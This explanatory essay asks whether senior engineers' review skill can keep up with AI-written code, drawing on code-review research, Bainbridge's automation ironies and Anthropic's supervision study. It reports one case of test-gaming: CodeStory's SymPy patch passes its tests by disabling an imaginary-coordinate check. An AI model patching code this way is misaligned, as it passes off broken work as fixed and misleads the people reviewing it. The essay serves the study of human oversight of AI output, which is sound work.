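# Senior Engineers' Judgment as the Check on AI-Written Software

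## Why would AI-written software depend on senior engineers' judgment?

Teams build software by making many changes to a shared codebase. For most of the field's history, people wrote those changes and other people reviewed them before they took effect. Coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write and test code changes with little step-by-step direction, now write many of the changes, but people still do much of the reviewing. The hardest reviews go to senior engineers, who have usually spent years building and repairing systems by hand and have the authority to reject a change.

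Some engineers and researchers think that relying on senior engineers to check AI-written software erodes the judgment it depends on. They argue that people learn to judge code by writing and debugging it, so an engineer who hands that work to an agent slowly gets worse at judging the agent's code, while the amount of that code grows. This argument matters only if experienced engineers contribute something to a code change that the agent and the automated tests do not.

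### One change, from design to release

SymPy, an open-source Python library for algebra, checks each new point in the plane and stops with an error if a coordinate has an imaginary part. A user found that the error also appeared for the ordinary point (1, 2) in a mode that leaves expressions unevaluated. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines the repair that CodeStory, an AI tool for fixing reported bugs, wrote for this bug.

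Fixing even a small bug involves a design decision, because somebody has to work out why the error appears and what a sound repair would be. In one SymPy bug, the function that extracts a number's imaginary part returned something in unevaluated mode that Python treats as "true" whatever the number was, so the check for imaginary coordinates rejected every point. SymPy's developers rewrote the check to test explicitly whether the imaginary part is zero. CodeStory's patch switched the check off in that mode.

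Automated tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. CodeStory's patch passed the tests attached to the bug in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports, and the point (1, 2) no longer caused a crash. But the patch also let through points with an imaginary coordinate, which the check existed to prevent, and no test tried one. Such a patch is usually called *plausible*, meaning that it satisfies a particular set of tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) explains that correctness is a wider claim about everything the program should handle, and a finite set of tests samples only part of that. Running more tests would cover more cases, but it wouldn't show that each expected result is itself right.

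Wang and colleagues studied three AI tools, now old, and estimated that about 11% of their test-passing patches were wrong. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) looked at agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 and found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Four maintainers of three projects judged 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The agents could not revise their work after criticism, as a human author would, and a rejection does not necessarily mean the code had a bug.

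A change that passes its tests normally goes into a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the main codebase. In code review, someone other than the author reads and approves that request. Google describes its process in a chapter of its book on software engineering. The author uploads the change with a description and looks over any automated comments. One or more reviewers then read it and comment, the author revises it one or more times, and a reviewer finally marks it "looks good to me". Google requires three kinds of approval. Another engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that others can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there, and someone recognised as proficient in the programming language agrees that it follows good practice. One person often gives all three approvals. If an intern and a tech lead who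 owns the code submit the same change, the intern needs an owner's approval, while the tech lead needs only a colleague's.

The reviewer would have had to look past the changed lines to judge the SymPy patch. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether CodeStory's repair was wrong by comparing the two repairs; they first had to read the definitions of two functions elsewhere in the library. Advinans' *What to look for in a code review*, a public copy of Google's guide for reviewers, warns that review tools usually show only a few lines around a change and tells reviewers to consider the whole system. It puts overall design ahead of every other concern and asks a human to check the tests, since "Tests do not test themselves".

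A patient junior engineer could have found the SymPy fault, but other faults can't be found in the code. Castle and Rubeck (2026), in *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*, describe patches that follow the instructions, match the local style and pass the available tests, but break an unwritten business rule. Only someone who knows the rule can object, and that tends to be whoever has worked on the system longest.

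Reviewers also need authority to object. The reviewers' guide says to refuse changes that leave the system in worse health, because most systems become complex through many small additions. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology startup, describes an engineer who approved two agent-built changes on the condition that the team fix a figure that would otherwise have passed as valid. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents said they were more likely to withhold approval from an AI-written change when they remained unsure about it. They also said they valued independent reasoning above tests or explanations. The survey relied on respondents' own accounts and did not observe their reviews.

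After approval, the author merges the change, and it reaches users in a later release. A defect that passes review is called an escaped defect. An approval record shows little about review depth, which is how much attention a reviewer gave the change. One approval at the startup covered an agent's reading of the change, a person's check of the agent's findings, and a person's decision, but the platform stored only the approval.

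### Bainbridge's ironies

The idea that automation makes the people who supervise it less capable is four decades older than coding agents. Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators in process plants in *Ironies of Automation*, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator with the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, chiefly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

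Taking over from an automatic system is a problem because skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new level of output with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent a long time watching an automatic system may handle the plant like a beginner. Operators also usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs more skill than average. Their knowledge suffers too, because people recall what they use often and come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the results, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, while failure to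 form skill means never acquiring the ability because a tool did the work that would have taught it.

Monitoring goes badly because even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, as experiments on vigilance have shown. Making the operator keep a log does not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even perfect alertness would not be enough. The operator has to judge whether the automatic system is doing the job well, but the company installed it because it does that job better than the operator.

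Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for part of every shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator. She added that if an operator must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed the operator can follow. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

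Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on other people's experiments, and not all of it transfers to software. A pull request can wait while a reviewer thinks, and she concluded that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The half-hour limit applies to staring at a display where almost nothing happens, whereas a reviewer reads one document after another and, on METR's figures, would find plenty to refuse. Her points about knowledge transfer better. Manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing, and engineers build a similar mental picture as they write code. An essay from the consultancy Thoughtworks describes engineers who could fluently explain software they had built years before, yet froze when asked about code an agent had delivered the previous week. The essay doesn't report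 how often this happens. The gap between the code a team has and the code its members understand is called comprehension debt.

### The paradox of supervision at Anthropic

Anthropic has made the best-known version of Bainbridge's argument about software. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 internal transcripts of sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, but supervising it requires coding skills that may weaken as engineers rely on it.

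Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year before, though more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. Several described losing practice. An engineer who debugs a hard problem by hand learns how the system works by reading documents and code that turn out to be irrelevant, whereas Claude goes straight to the fault. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the idea of a very talented junior, and said it took experience to see the danger. One interviewee worried less about losing the ability to work alone than about losing the ability to use AI safely.

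Others on the staff disagreed, for different reasons. One said that the AI still made them think problems through and had sped up some of their learning. Another conceded that their skills were atrophying but said they could come back if needed, and "I just don't need them anymore!" A third said they had lost only lesser skills, such as making charts, and could still write the critical code well. A fourth rejected the notion of getting rusty because it assumes that coding will one day return to the way it was before AI.

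The second and fourth replies are about writing code unaided, so they leave open the paradox's question of whether someone who no longer writes code can still spot a bad change. Some staff compared the shift to earlier moves to higher-level programming languages, after which most engineers lost a deep understanding of how memory works but software development continued. One weakness of this comparison is that engineers rarely inspect the machine code a compiler produces from those languages, whereas the same staff reported validating Claude's work, particularly when the stakes were high.

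The study is not conclusive, for reasons Anthropic lists. Answers were not anonymous, and every respondent worked for the company that makes the tool. People with strong opinions about Claude were probably likelier to respond, and the interviewees were the first 53 people who did. The figures for the previous year rest on memory. Anthropic suspects that staff may have overstated Claude's benefits, which if anything makes their willingness to voice the worry more telling. The transcripts give firmer evidence that people were stepping in less, since the average number of human turns in a session fell from 6.2 to 4.1 between February and August 2025. Nobody tested whether their skills had changed. The models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, both since superseded, and Anthropic says the findings probably do not generalise to other organisations.

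The World Economic Forum's 2026 opinion piece *The oversight paradox* extends the argument to lawyers and radiologists. It concludes that a better AI system can weaken human oversight because the overseer gets less practice, but it reports no measurements of professionals' ability before and after they began using AI.

### Five premises

Set out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Human review catches defects that matter.
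2. Catching them takes skill that people keep up by practice.
3. Reliance on AI removes the practice.
4. The volume of AI-written code grows.
5. Nothing else fills the gap.

The four premises can be combined in a simple formula. If a team submits *N* changes with an average of *d* defects each, and review finds a share *c* of those defects before the team merges the changes (the catch rate), then *N* × *d* × (1 − *c*) defects escape. The first three premises concern *c* and the fourth concerns *N*. With invented figures, 1,000 changes at 0.1 defects each and a catch rate of 60% let 40 defects through. If the number of changes rises by 67% while *d* and *c* stay the same, 67 defects escape, and review would have to catch 76% to bring the figure back to 40. None of the premises concerns *d*. Even if the catch rate fell to 50% at the higher number of changes, agents could hold escaped defects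 at 40 by putting a little under half as many defects into each change, so a weaker check does not by itself mean worse software.

Researchers can test the first premise directly by planting known defects in realistic changes and counting how many of them reviewers find, or by tracing bugs that reached users back to the reviews that passed them. Either way they need to sort the defects by kind, because *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that reviewers overwhelmingly attend to surface defects and style, and that design documents and dedicated architecture reviews protect a system's structure better. If that is right, review of individual pull requests matters less than its defenders suppose, but senior judgment still matters because somebody has to write and approve those documents. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises findings by Duma and colleagues that many AI-written pull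 requests receive no review, and that the humans involved are often steering the agent rather than independently reading its code.

Giving the same flawed changes to reviewers with different amounts of experience would show whether experience helps. A separate test, comparing equally experienced reviewers who do and do not still write code, would show whether writing code helps maintain the skill. Reviewing may be enough practice. Ed Frederici, chief technology officer of the software company Appfire, told IT Brew for *How to prevent skill atrophy in the age of AI-assisted coding* that he no longer writes code day to day for the business and keeps up his architecture skills by thinking critically about everything the company develops. The Thoughtworks essay argues the opposite, that without hands-on practice senior developers will become "unable to discern what good looks like". Both views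 rest only on professional experience.

So far, the evidence on the third premise is mostly engineers' reports about their own work. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers reported that with AI they break large problems into parts less often, step through code with a debugger less and read less documentation. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which followed engineers over time, proposes the term "supervisory engineering work" for the evaluating and correcting they now do. Those engineers also felt that they spent less time on testing, but they may not count checking an AI's output as testing. Engineers may be practicing some skills less and others more. These reports don't measure skill loss, which would take repeated tests of the same engineers working without AI.

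Whether reviewers can keep up depends on how much code each of them has to read and how many hours they have to read it. Anthropic saw merged pull requests per engineer per day rise by 67% when its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. If colleagues review one another's work and the changes are no smaller, each engineer's reading load rises by about as much. Thoughtworks' *The commoditization of code* explains that this is a problem because code has become easier to write but not easier to understand.

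Progress in AI is most likely to weaken the fifth premise. Testing that premise means running the substitutes for engineers' judgment on the same planted defects and seeing which defects only people find. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), an interview study with five practitioners, describes teams that no longer rely on review alone. They set preventive rules before the agent starts and run automatic checks on its output, with human oversight as a third layer. Castle and Rubeck try to capture the expert's judgment. Each time a person rejects a plausible repair, the team writes the broken rule into the repository, and later repairs must follow it. In their small trial, on an invented application with one AI model, three versions of the program passed all 8 cases that had gone through this process. On 21 cases held back from the agent, they passed 14, 16 and 17. The written rules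 preserved judgments people had already made but only partly covered new situations.

Problems can arise even if some of the premises are false. If the third is false and engineers keep their skills, the fourth and fifth still imply that a team will have more code than it can read carefully. If the fifth is false, engineers may well lose skill without the software getting worse, which is roughly the position of the Anthropic engineer who no longer needs those skills.

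### Three ways to miss the same bug

Suppose a reviewer approves the SymPy patch. The reviewer may have lost the skill to see what the altered check now lets through, or never had it. Or the reviewer could have seen the problem but only glanced at the patch because the agent's last fifty had been fine. This is automation complacency, which means checking a usually reliable system less than its real error rate warrants. Automation bias is a related failure in which people follow the system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, as when a reviewer notices the odd condition and assumes the agent had a reason for it. Finally, the reviewer may have been capable and willing but overloaded, with forty other changes waiting.

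Overload, inattention and lost skill can all let the same bug through, so a count of escaped defects cannot separate them. Frederici told IT Brew that when a developer's defect rate, scalability problems or security incidents go up, "that person's begun to lose their ability". But an overloaded developer would produce the same numbers. A better test is to give the reviewer the same kind of change again under different conditions. If the reviewer finds the fault when given more time, the cause was probably overload. If they find it only after a warning that a fault is there, inattention is more likely, and if they miss it even then, they probably lack the skill. Reviewers who have lost the skill may need practice without AI, while overloaded reviewers need a shorter queue.

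Asking engineers which of these applies to them may not work. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) draws on a 2024 paper in which Joyner and colleagues distinguish automation bias, complacency and skill decay, and warn that AI assistants may impair people's abilities in ways they cannot detect in themselves. If so, a survey like Anthropic's could miss much of the skill loss it asks about.

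## How much does human code review catch, and does experience help?

Lost skill, poor attention and overload matter only if reviewers were catching important defects to begin with. Researchers have studied code review since the 1970s, and some of the highest catch rates come from the oldest work. In 1976 Fagan described the code inspection, in which a group read a program line by line and discussed it in long meetings. On the IBM system he studied, inspection found 38 defects per thousand lines of code, while unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, found 8. *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) puts inspection's share at 82% of all the defects found. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) cites a later estimate of 60% by Boehm and Basili.

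Neither figure applies easily to a modern pull request. Both are percentages of the defects that somebody eventually found, so the true catch rate was probably lower. Some researchers also count only code that makes the program fail as a defect, while others count any departure from good quality, including a badly chosen name. And Fagan's inspectors did far more work than most reviewers do now, who read a change on screen and type a few comments.

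It is hard to measure what share of defects this lighter kind of review catches, because nobody knows how many defects an ordinary change contains. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) traced hundreds of bugs in open-source projects back to the pull requests that introduced them, but it picked those cases to score AI reviewers, so they don't show how often human reviewers let a bug through. Most research has instead looked at reviewers' comments or at whether well-reviewed code breaks less often after release.

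### What reviewers comment on

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, compared what people at Microsoft wanted from review with what they got. They watched 17 people review real changes, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted the 570 comments in 200 randomly chosen discussion threads by subject. Finding defects was the most popular reason for reviewing, and 44% of the programmers ranked it first. But only 78 comments (14%) concerned a defect, and most of those pointed out small logic errors, such as a wrong condition in an *if* statement. Six of the 570 raised a high-level problem. Reviewers more often suggested improvements that wouldn't change the program's behaviour (29%), such as deleting unused code or making the code easier to read. The next largest group of comments came from people trying to understand the change.

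These percentages describe conversations, so they can't be converted into a catch rate. A change without defects produces no comments about defects, however good the reviewer is. Bacchelli and Bird also sampled only threads with at least two comments, which leaves out any defect that an author fixed without replying. Their interviews did give them reason to think that reviewers missed things. Interviewees complained about colleagues who commented on formatting because it was easy, and a senior developer had often seen reviewers do this while overlooking security problems in the same change. Bacchelli and Bird warned teams that relying on review to find defects "may be fraught".

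Mäntylä and Lassenius classified the problems reviewers raised in two sets of code reviews. For the first, Mäntylä observed and recorded nine review meetings at a company that made engineering-design software. The second consisted of the written findings of 23 student reviews. The two sets contained 388 and 371 defects. A *functional* defect may make the program fail when it runs, while an *evolvability* defect makes the code harder to understand or change. After false alarms were removed, 77% of the company's defects and 85% of the students' were evolvability defects. Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects*, found a similar split, about 75 to 25, in more than 1,400 changes that review had prompted in two open-source projects.

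One reason for the split is that authors usually test their code before anyone reviews it. At the company, developers had to run quick checks first, so the functional defects that reached the meeting were ones those checks had missed. Reviewers still found eight or more functional defects per meeting, about a fifth of everything they raised, although a meeting could cover up to 5,000 lines. The fault in the SymPy patch was a functional defect of this kind.

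These results only partly support the complaint in *The End of Code Review* that reviewers overwhelmingly attend to surface defects and style. Reviewers do find far more maintainability defects than bugs, but many of those defects are not about style. At the company, only about a tenth of the maintainability defects concerned layout, such as indentation and blank lines. More than half (55%) concerned structure, such as a function in the wrong part of the program or a home-made solution to a problem that an existing component already solved. Structural defects made up roughly four in ten of all the genuine defects the company's reviewers found.

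Structural problems also slow programmers down. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment by Bandi and colleagues with two systems that did the same thing, one of them harder to maintain. Programmers took 28% longer to add features to the harder system and 36% longer to fix its errors. Those delays add up over ten years of maintenance but hardly matter for software that is thrown away after a month. If review mostly protects the code's structure, weaker review would first slow down work on the code, and the number of bugs might not change for some time.

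### Does better-reviewed code break less often?

The other approach compares the parts of a system that got more review with the parts that got less. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, did this for three large open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. They measured *coverage*, the share of a component's changes that were reviewed, and *participation*, how much reviewers engaged with those changes, for instance by discussing them before approval. They estimated that low coverage was associated with up to two extra defects per component after release, and low participation with up to five. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices*, extended the work and also found a link between defects and reviewers' expertise.

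This evidence is correlational, because nobody assigned components to good or bad review at random. The number of defects that escape review also depends on how many the code had to begin with. Suppose a difficult component starts with 20 defects and careful reviewers catch 60% of them, while an easy one starts with 5 and careless reviewers catch 20%. Eight defects escape from the difficult component and four from the easy one, so careful review would be correlated with worse software. The bias can also run the other way. A disciplined team may both discuss its changes at length and write better tests, which would make review look more effective than it is.

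McIntosh and colleagues tried to allow for this by including each component's size, complexity and amount of recent change in their statistical model. Krutauz and colleagues repeated the analysis on the same Qt data and then on six releases of Google's Chrome browser, and could not confirm that the review measures helped to predict defects. For Qt 5.0, their model explained 62% of the variation in defects between components with the review measures and 61% without them. For Chrome, leaving out the review measures never reduced the explained variation by more than two percentage points. Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues (2016), in *A Study of the Quality-Impacting Practices of Modern Code Review*, had already found no relationship between the earlier coverage and participation measures and defects at Sony Mobile.

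Two careful teams could get different answers from the same data because so many of the measures are correlated. Large components tend to have more authors, more changes, more past defects and more reviews. Analysts usually drop one of any closely correlated pair of measures, and they have to judge which one. McIntosh and colleagues dropped past defects from their model of Qt 5.0, while Krutauz and colleagues kept them. Krutauz and colleagues discussed the discrepancy with McIntosh, who said he had not expected review measures to matter more than traditional ones such as size.

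They then tried a Bayesian network, a model that maps which measures depend on which others instead of treating each one as a separate cause of defects. Three measures were directly linked to defects after release: the component's past defects, its size, and the number of people who had contributed less than 5% of its changes. Review measures affected defects only through other measures. Having five or more reviewers raised a component's chance of a defect after release from 20% to 33%. The reviewers presumably didn't cause the defects, and in the model the increase came through the number of people who had worked on the component.

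These findings do not show that review is useless. Chrome requires a review of every change, so its data cannot show what would happen without one. The length of a discussion and the speed of an approval are also crude measures of whether the reviewer understood the change, and Krutauz and colleagues accept that individual reviews find defects. The evidence supports a modest form of the argument's first premise, that human review catches defects that matter. Reviewers find functional defects that testing missed and a larger number of structural problems, but the share they miss is unknown, and nobody has shown convincingly that more review leads to fewer bugs for users.

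### What a senior reviewer brings

Senior engineers usually have general expertise from years of programming, knowledge of the particular codebase, and the authority to refuse a change. They tend to acquire these together, and most studies don't separate them. The difference matters because relying on coding agents would affect each one differently. An engineer might take years to lose general skill, but a team could lose track of its own codebase within months if agents wrote most of it, while authority would remain because it comes with the job.

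Evidence that general expertise raises the share of defects that reviewers catch is mixed. Krutauz and colleagues report that, in a 1998 study by Porter and colleagues, the reviewers' level of expertise was the best predictor of how many defects a review found, and changing the review process made a negligible difference. But expertise here may include knowledge of the system as well as general skill.

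Comparing professionals with students has the same weakness. The largest difference Mäntylä and Lassenius saw between their two groups was that the company's reviewers found more design-level problems. They asked for functionality to move from one part of the program to another, and occasionally saw that the program needed a new component, which the students never did. The students more often pointed to individual statements. However, the professionals were reviewing products of more than a million lines, mostly in an area of the code where they worked every day, whereas the students were reviewing classes of about 188 lines on average. Mäntylä and Lassenius themselves point out that a small exercise has little architecture to criticise.

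*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson et al., 2013) came closer to isolating general expertise, because all its reviewers were new to the code. The study hired 30 developers to search a small web application for security flaws. None of them found every confirmed flaw, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or more effective. Developers who reported more real flaws also reported more false ones, so part of the difference between them may have been willingness to report. Thirty people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from experience, and many experienced developers never do security work. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that years of experience alone make someone a good reviewer of unfamiliar code.

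Some of the variation between reviewers may have little to do with experience. In *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) planted extra defects in changes to an open-source program and had 50 people, mostly professional developers, review them. They also measured each person's working memory, which is how much someone can hold in mind at once. People with more working memory were moderately better at finding *delocalized* defects, which a reviewer can see only by combining code from different places, but it made almost no difference for other defects. The SymPy fault was delocalized.

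The same experiment tested whether the order in which reviewers see the parts of a change affects how efficiently they work, but the results were inconclusive. Reviewers found a larger share of the defects in the small change than in the larger ones, which suggests that a team can catch a larger share of defects with the same reviewers by splitting up its changes.

There is better evidence that knowing the codebase helps. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% of the programmers said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback. They described that feedback as deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects, while reviewers who didn't know the files tended to comment on naming and style. Bacchelli and Bird also observed that reviewers who owned the changed files often skipped the author's description and went straight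 to the code, while others had to work out what the change was for. Interviewees said their main difficulty was understanding the change, and programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that required the most understanding.

In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) examined review comments rather than survey opinions, which could simply reflect a shared belief about expertise. They trained a program to tell useful comments from useless ones and ran it on about 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects. Reviewers who had already changed or reviewed a file made more useful comments on it. The proportion of useful comments also rose sharply during a reviewer's first year at the company and then levelled off. This looks more like people learning a particular company's code and habits than improving their general judgment, which should take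 much longer than a year. But a comment can be useful without catching a defect, and they did not count the defects that reviewers missed.

Data on defects after release offer some weak support for the idea that expertise helps. Krutauz and colleagues included two measures of expertise in their models. One counted the changes to a component that none of its main contributors had written or approved, and it was statistically significantly associated with defects in five of the six Chrome releases. The other counted the earlier changes to the component that the typical reviewer had written or reviewed, and it was significant in only two. They regard even the first result as inconsistent, because the strength of the association varied a great deal between releases. Their Bayesian network showed no direct link between any review measure and defects.

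Of the three, knowledge of the codebase has the most evidence behind it, but that evidence is all surveys and correlations. None of these studies compared equally skilled reviewers who did and did not know the code on the same change. If the finding is right, the most immediate danger from coding agents is comprehension debt, because an experienced engineer reviewing code that nobody on the team wrote is in much the same position as Edmundson's hired developers. The danger would be smaller if engineers could learn a codebase by reviewing it, and all but one of Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees said that learning was among their reasons for doing reviews. But engineers might not read an agent's changes closely enough to learn from them.

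More recently, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used practitioners' blog posts and Reddit threads to build a theory of how coding agents affect software. In this theory, whether agents help or harm a team's code depends on its members' expertise and how the team organises review. The researchers present these claims as hypotheses for others to test. Their work shows that many practitioners think expertise matters, which is weaker evidence than a measured difference in what experts catch.

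There is hardly any direct evidence on whether a reviewer's authority makes review more effective. Authority can't help a reviewer see a defect, but it affects whether the defect gets fixed. The formula in the previous section assumes that every defect a reviewer finds gets fixed. That assumption is wrong when an author under pressure to ship can ignore a junior colleague's objection. The nearest measure in these studies is the number of changes that only their own author approved. Krutauz and colleagues found that it had little effect on later defects in Qt. But that measure compares having a second person's approval with having none. It doesn't show whether a senior engineer's objection stops more bad changes than the same objection from a junior one.

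In practice, the people with authority over code are often those who know it well, as with Google's code owners. One of the Microsoft programmers said that with familiar code "I can be more insistent on it". A company could keep its approval rules unchanged while its code owners gradually lost their knowledge of the code.

### Judgment before any code exists

All of this research concerns code that is already written. Much of what people value in senior engineers comes earlier, when they decide what to build, how to divide it up, and which existing parts to leave alone. Early interviews with 23 people at Microsoft identified checking the high-level design as one of four main reasons for code review, yet only six of Bacchelli and Bird's 570 comments dealt with high-level issues. Comment counts can't show whether the teams had settled their designs beforehand, reviewers missed the problems,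 or reviewers thought it was too late to object because the code already existed.

The company that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied reviewed its designs before coding, but its code reviewers still found misplaced functionality that the design reviews had missed. Mäntylä and Lassenius couldn't say how much the design reviews had caught, because they had no detailed data on them. They cite an industrial study of document inspections in which only 17% of the faults that inspectors found would have carried through into the code. Inspectors of documents, like reviewers of code, seem to spend most of their effort on problems that would never make the program fail.

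Design judgment is harder to measure than a catch rate because a design has no planted defects to count. A poor design may never cause a reported bug, but over the years it makes changes take longer than they should. Testing judgment directly would mean giving the same requirements to engineers with different amounts of experience, building what each of them designed, and timing other people as they changed the results. Bandi and colleagues did only the last part. Their experiment showed that structure can add about a third to the time a change takes, but it did not test whether senior engineers choose better structures than others do.

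## Does relying on AI wear down experienced engineers' skill?

Some of Anthropic's staff pointed out that engineers learn much of what they know about a codebase while debugging it. According to *Agents That Teach* (2026), they learn by searching for answers, weighing solutions and writing a fix they understand and can defend. A developer who pastes the error into an agent skips all of these steps.

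Reviewers rely on what those steps taught them. To see the fault in the SymPy patch, a reviewer had to know what the library's imaginary-part function returns in unevaluated mode. An engineer who had once debugged that function would probably remember, but one who had always left such bugs to an agent would have to work it out from the code or trust the agent's description.

Agarwal and colleagues, whose theory of code review draws on practitioners' writing, connect these steps into feedback loops. In one, agents produce more changes, so reviewers skim. They learn less than they would from careful reading, which makes their later reviews worse. In another, engineers spend less time writing code and more time reviewing it, which eventually harms their reviewing because, in this theory, the ability to review depends on the ability to write code. As one practitioner put it, "How can you review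 what you do not yet know how to build?" Shallow reviews also deprive programmers of criticism that would improve their own code. In a third loop, a team that skims an agent's changes to a codebase builds up comprehension debt, and then understands less of the code surrounding the next change.

Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, used an AI model to discard irrelevant ones, and drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. Three AI coders labelled the documents. One was told to read neutrally, one to look for ways that agents weaken review, and one to look for ways that they strengthen it. Every label had to include a word-for-word quotation. The researchers then worked through nearly 5,000 labels, largely by hand, and settled on 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

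The theory has not been tested, and its sources overrepresent early adopters and companies with something to sell. AI may have written some of the articles. Agarwal and colleagues also acknowledge that another team might have drawn the relationships differently.

The theory also gives the direction of each relationship but not its size, and in a loop the sizes can determine whether skill levels off or keeps falling. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer's skill starts at 100, and that each year they lose 10% of it and regain 6 points from the reviewing they still do. Their skill falls until it levels off at 60, where the yearly loss equals the gain. If the gain also shrinks as skill falls, because weaker reviewers learn less from each review, there may be no level at which the decline stops. Practitioners' accounts are not enough to distinguish these cases.

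Some behavioural evidence suggests that experienced developers write less code when AI tools are in use. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu and Medappa (2025) examined open-source projects after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The more experienced core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and produced 19% less original code. Less experienced contributors accounted for most of the gain in the projects' output, and code written after Copilot arrived needed more rework to meet the projects' standards. Experienced developers can therefore lose writing practice without delegating anything themselves, because other people's AI-assisted code takes up their time. But the study measured activity rather than skill, and developers who write less code may be no worse at judging it.

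Surveys mainly show that engineers worry that relying on AI wears down their skill. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh, and 73% agreed that AI-assisted development may harm collaboration, learning or skill growth.

### A trial with developers learning a new library

The best controlled evidence about programmers comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which reports a trial at Anthropic. The researchers recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used Python at least weekly for more than a year but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once. Each had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio from a written explanation. All of them could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could see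 their code and would write the correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers encouraged them to work as quickly as possible.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the no-AI group's score, though Anthropic describes the AI group as scoring 17% lower. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance.

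The quiz focused on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, because Shen and Tamkin considered these most important for overseeing AI-written code. The widest gap was in debugging. They suspect this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors, including mistakes about Trio itself, and had to resolve them alone, which would have given them practice at debugging.

Not everyone who used AI did badly. Shen and Tamkin reviewed the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six working styles.

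| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions and solved the task themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions and ended by leaving the coding to it | 4 | 22 | 35% |
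| Relied on it to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The twelve people who used the AI to understand the task averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, and the other twelve averaged about 33%. This doesn't establish that AI is harmless to people who ask it good questions, because participants chose their own styles. A curious person may both ask follow-up questions and remember more. If so, telling an incurious colleague to ask questions would help less than the averages suggest. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) also notes that the groups are small and that Shen and Tamkin report no formal test of where the effect is concentrated.

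The trial measured failure to learn a new skill rather than loss of an existing one, since nobody in it knew Trio beforehand and the session lasted about 75 minutes. The quiz came straight after the task, so the trial can't show whether the gap would have lasted. People who coded by hand may have forgotten much of what they learned a month later, and those who used AI may have caught up once they worked with Trio regularly.

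The result still matters for experienced engineers, because they are beginners with any unfamiliar library or new part of a system. A senior engineer who has an agent build a service with a tool they have never used is in much the same position as the four people who left all the coding to the AI. Their comprehension debt can grow even if they keep all their general skill, because they may not learn what they need to review that service.

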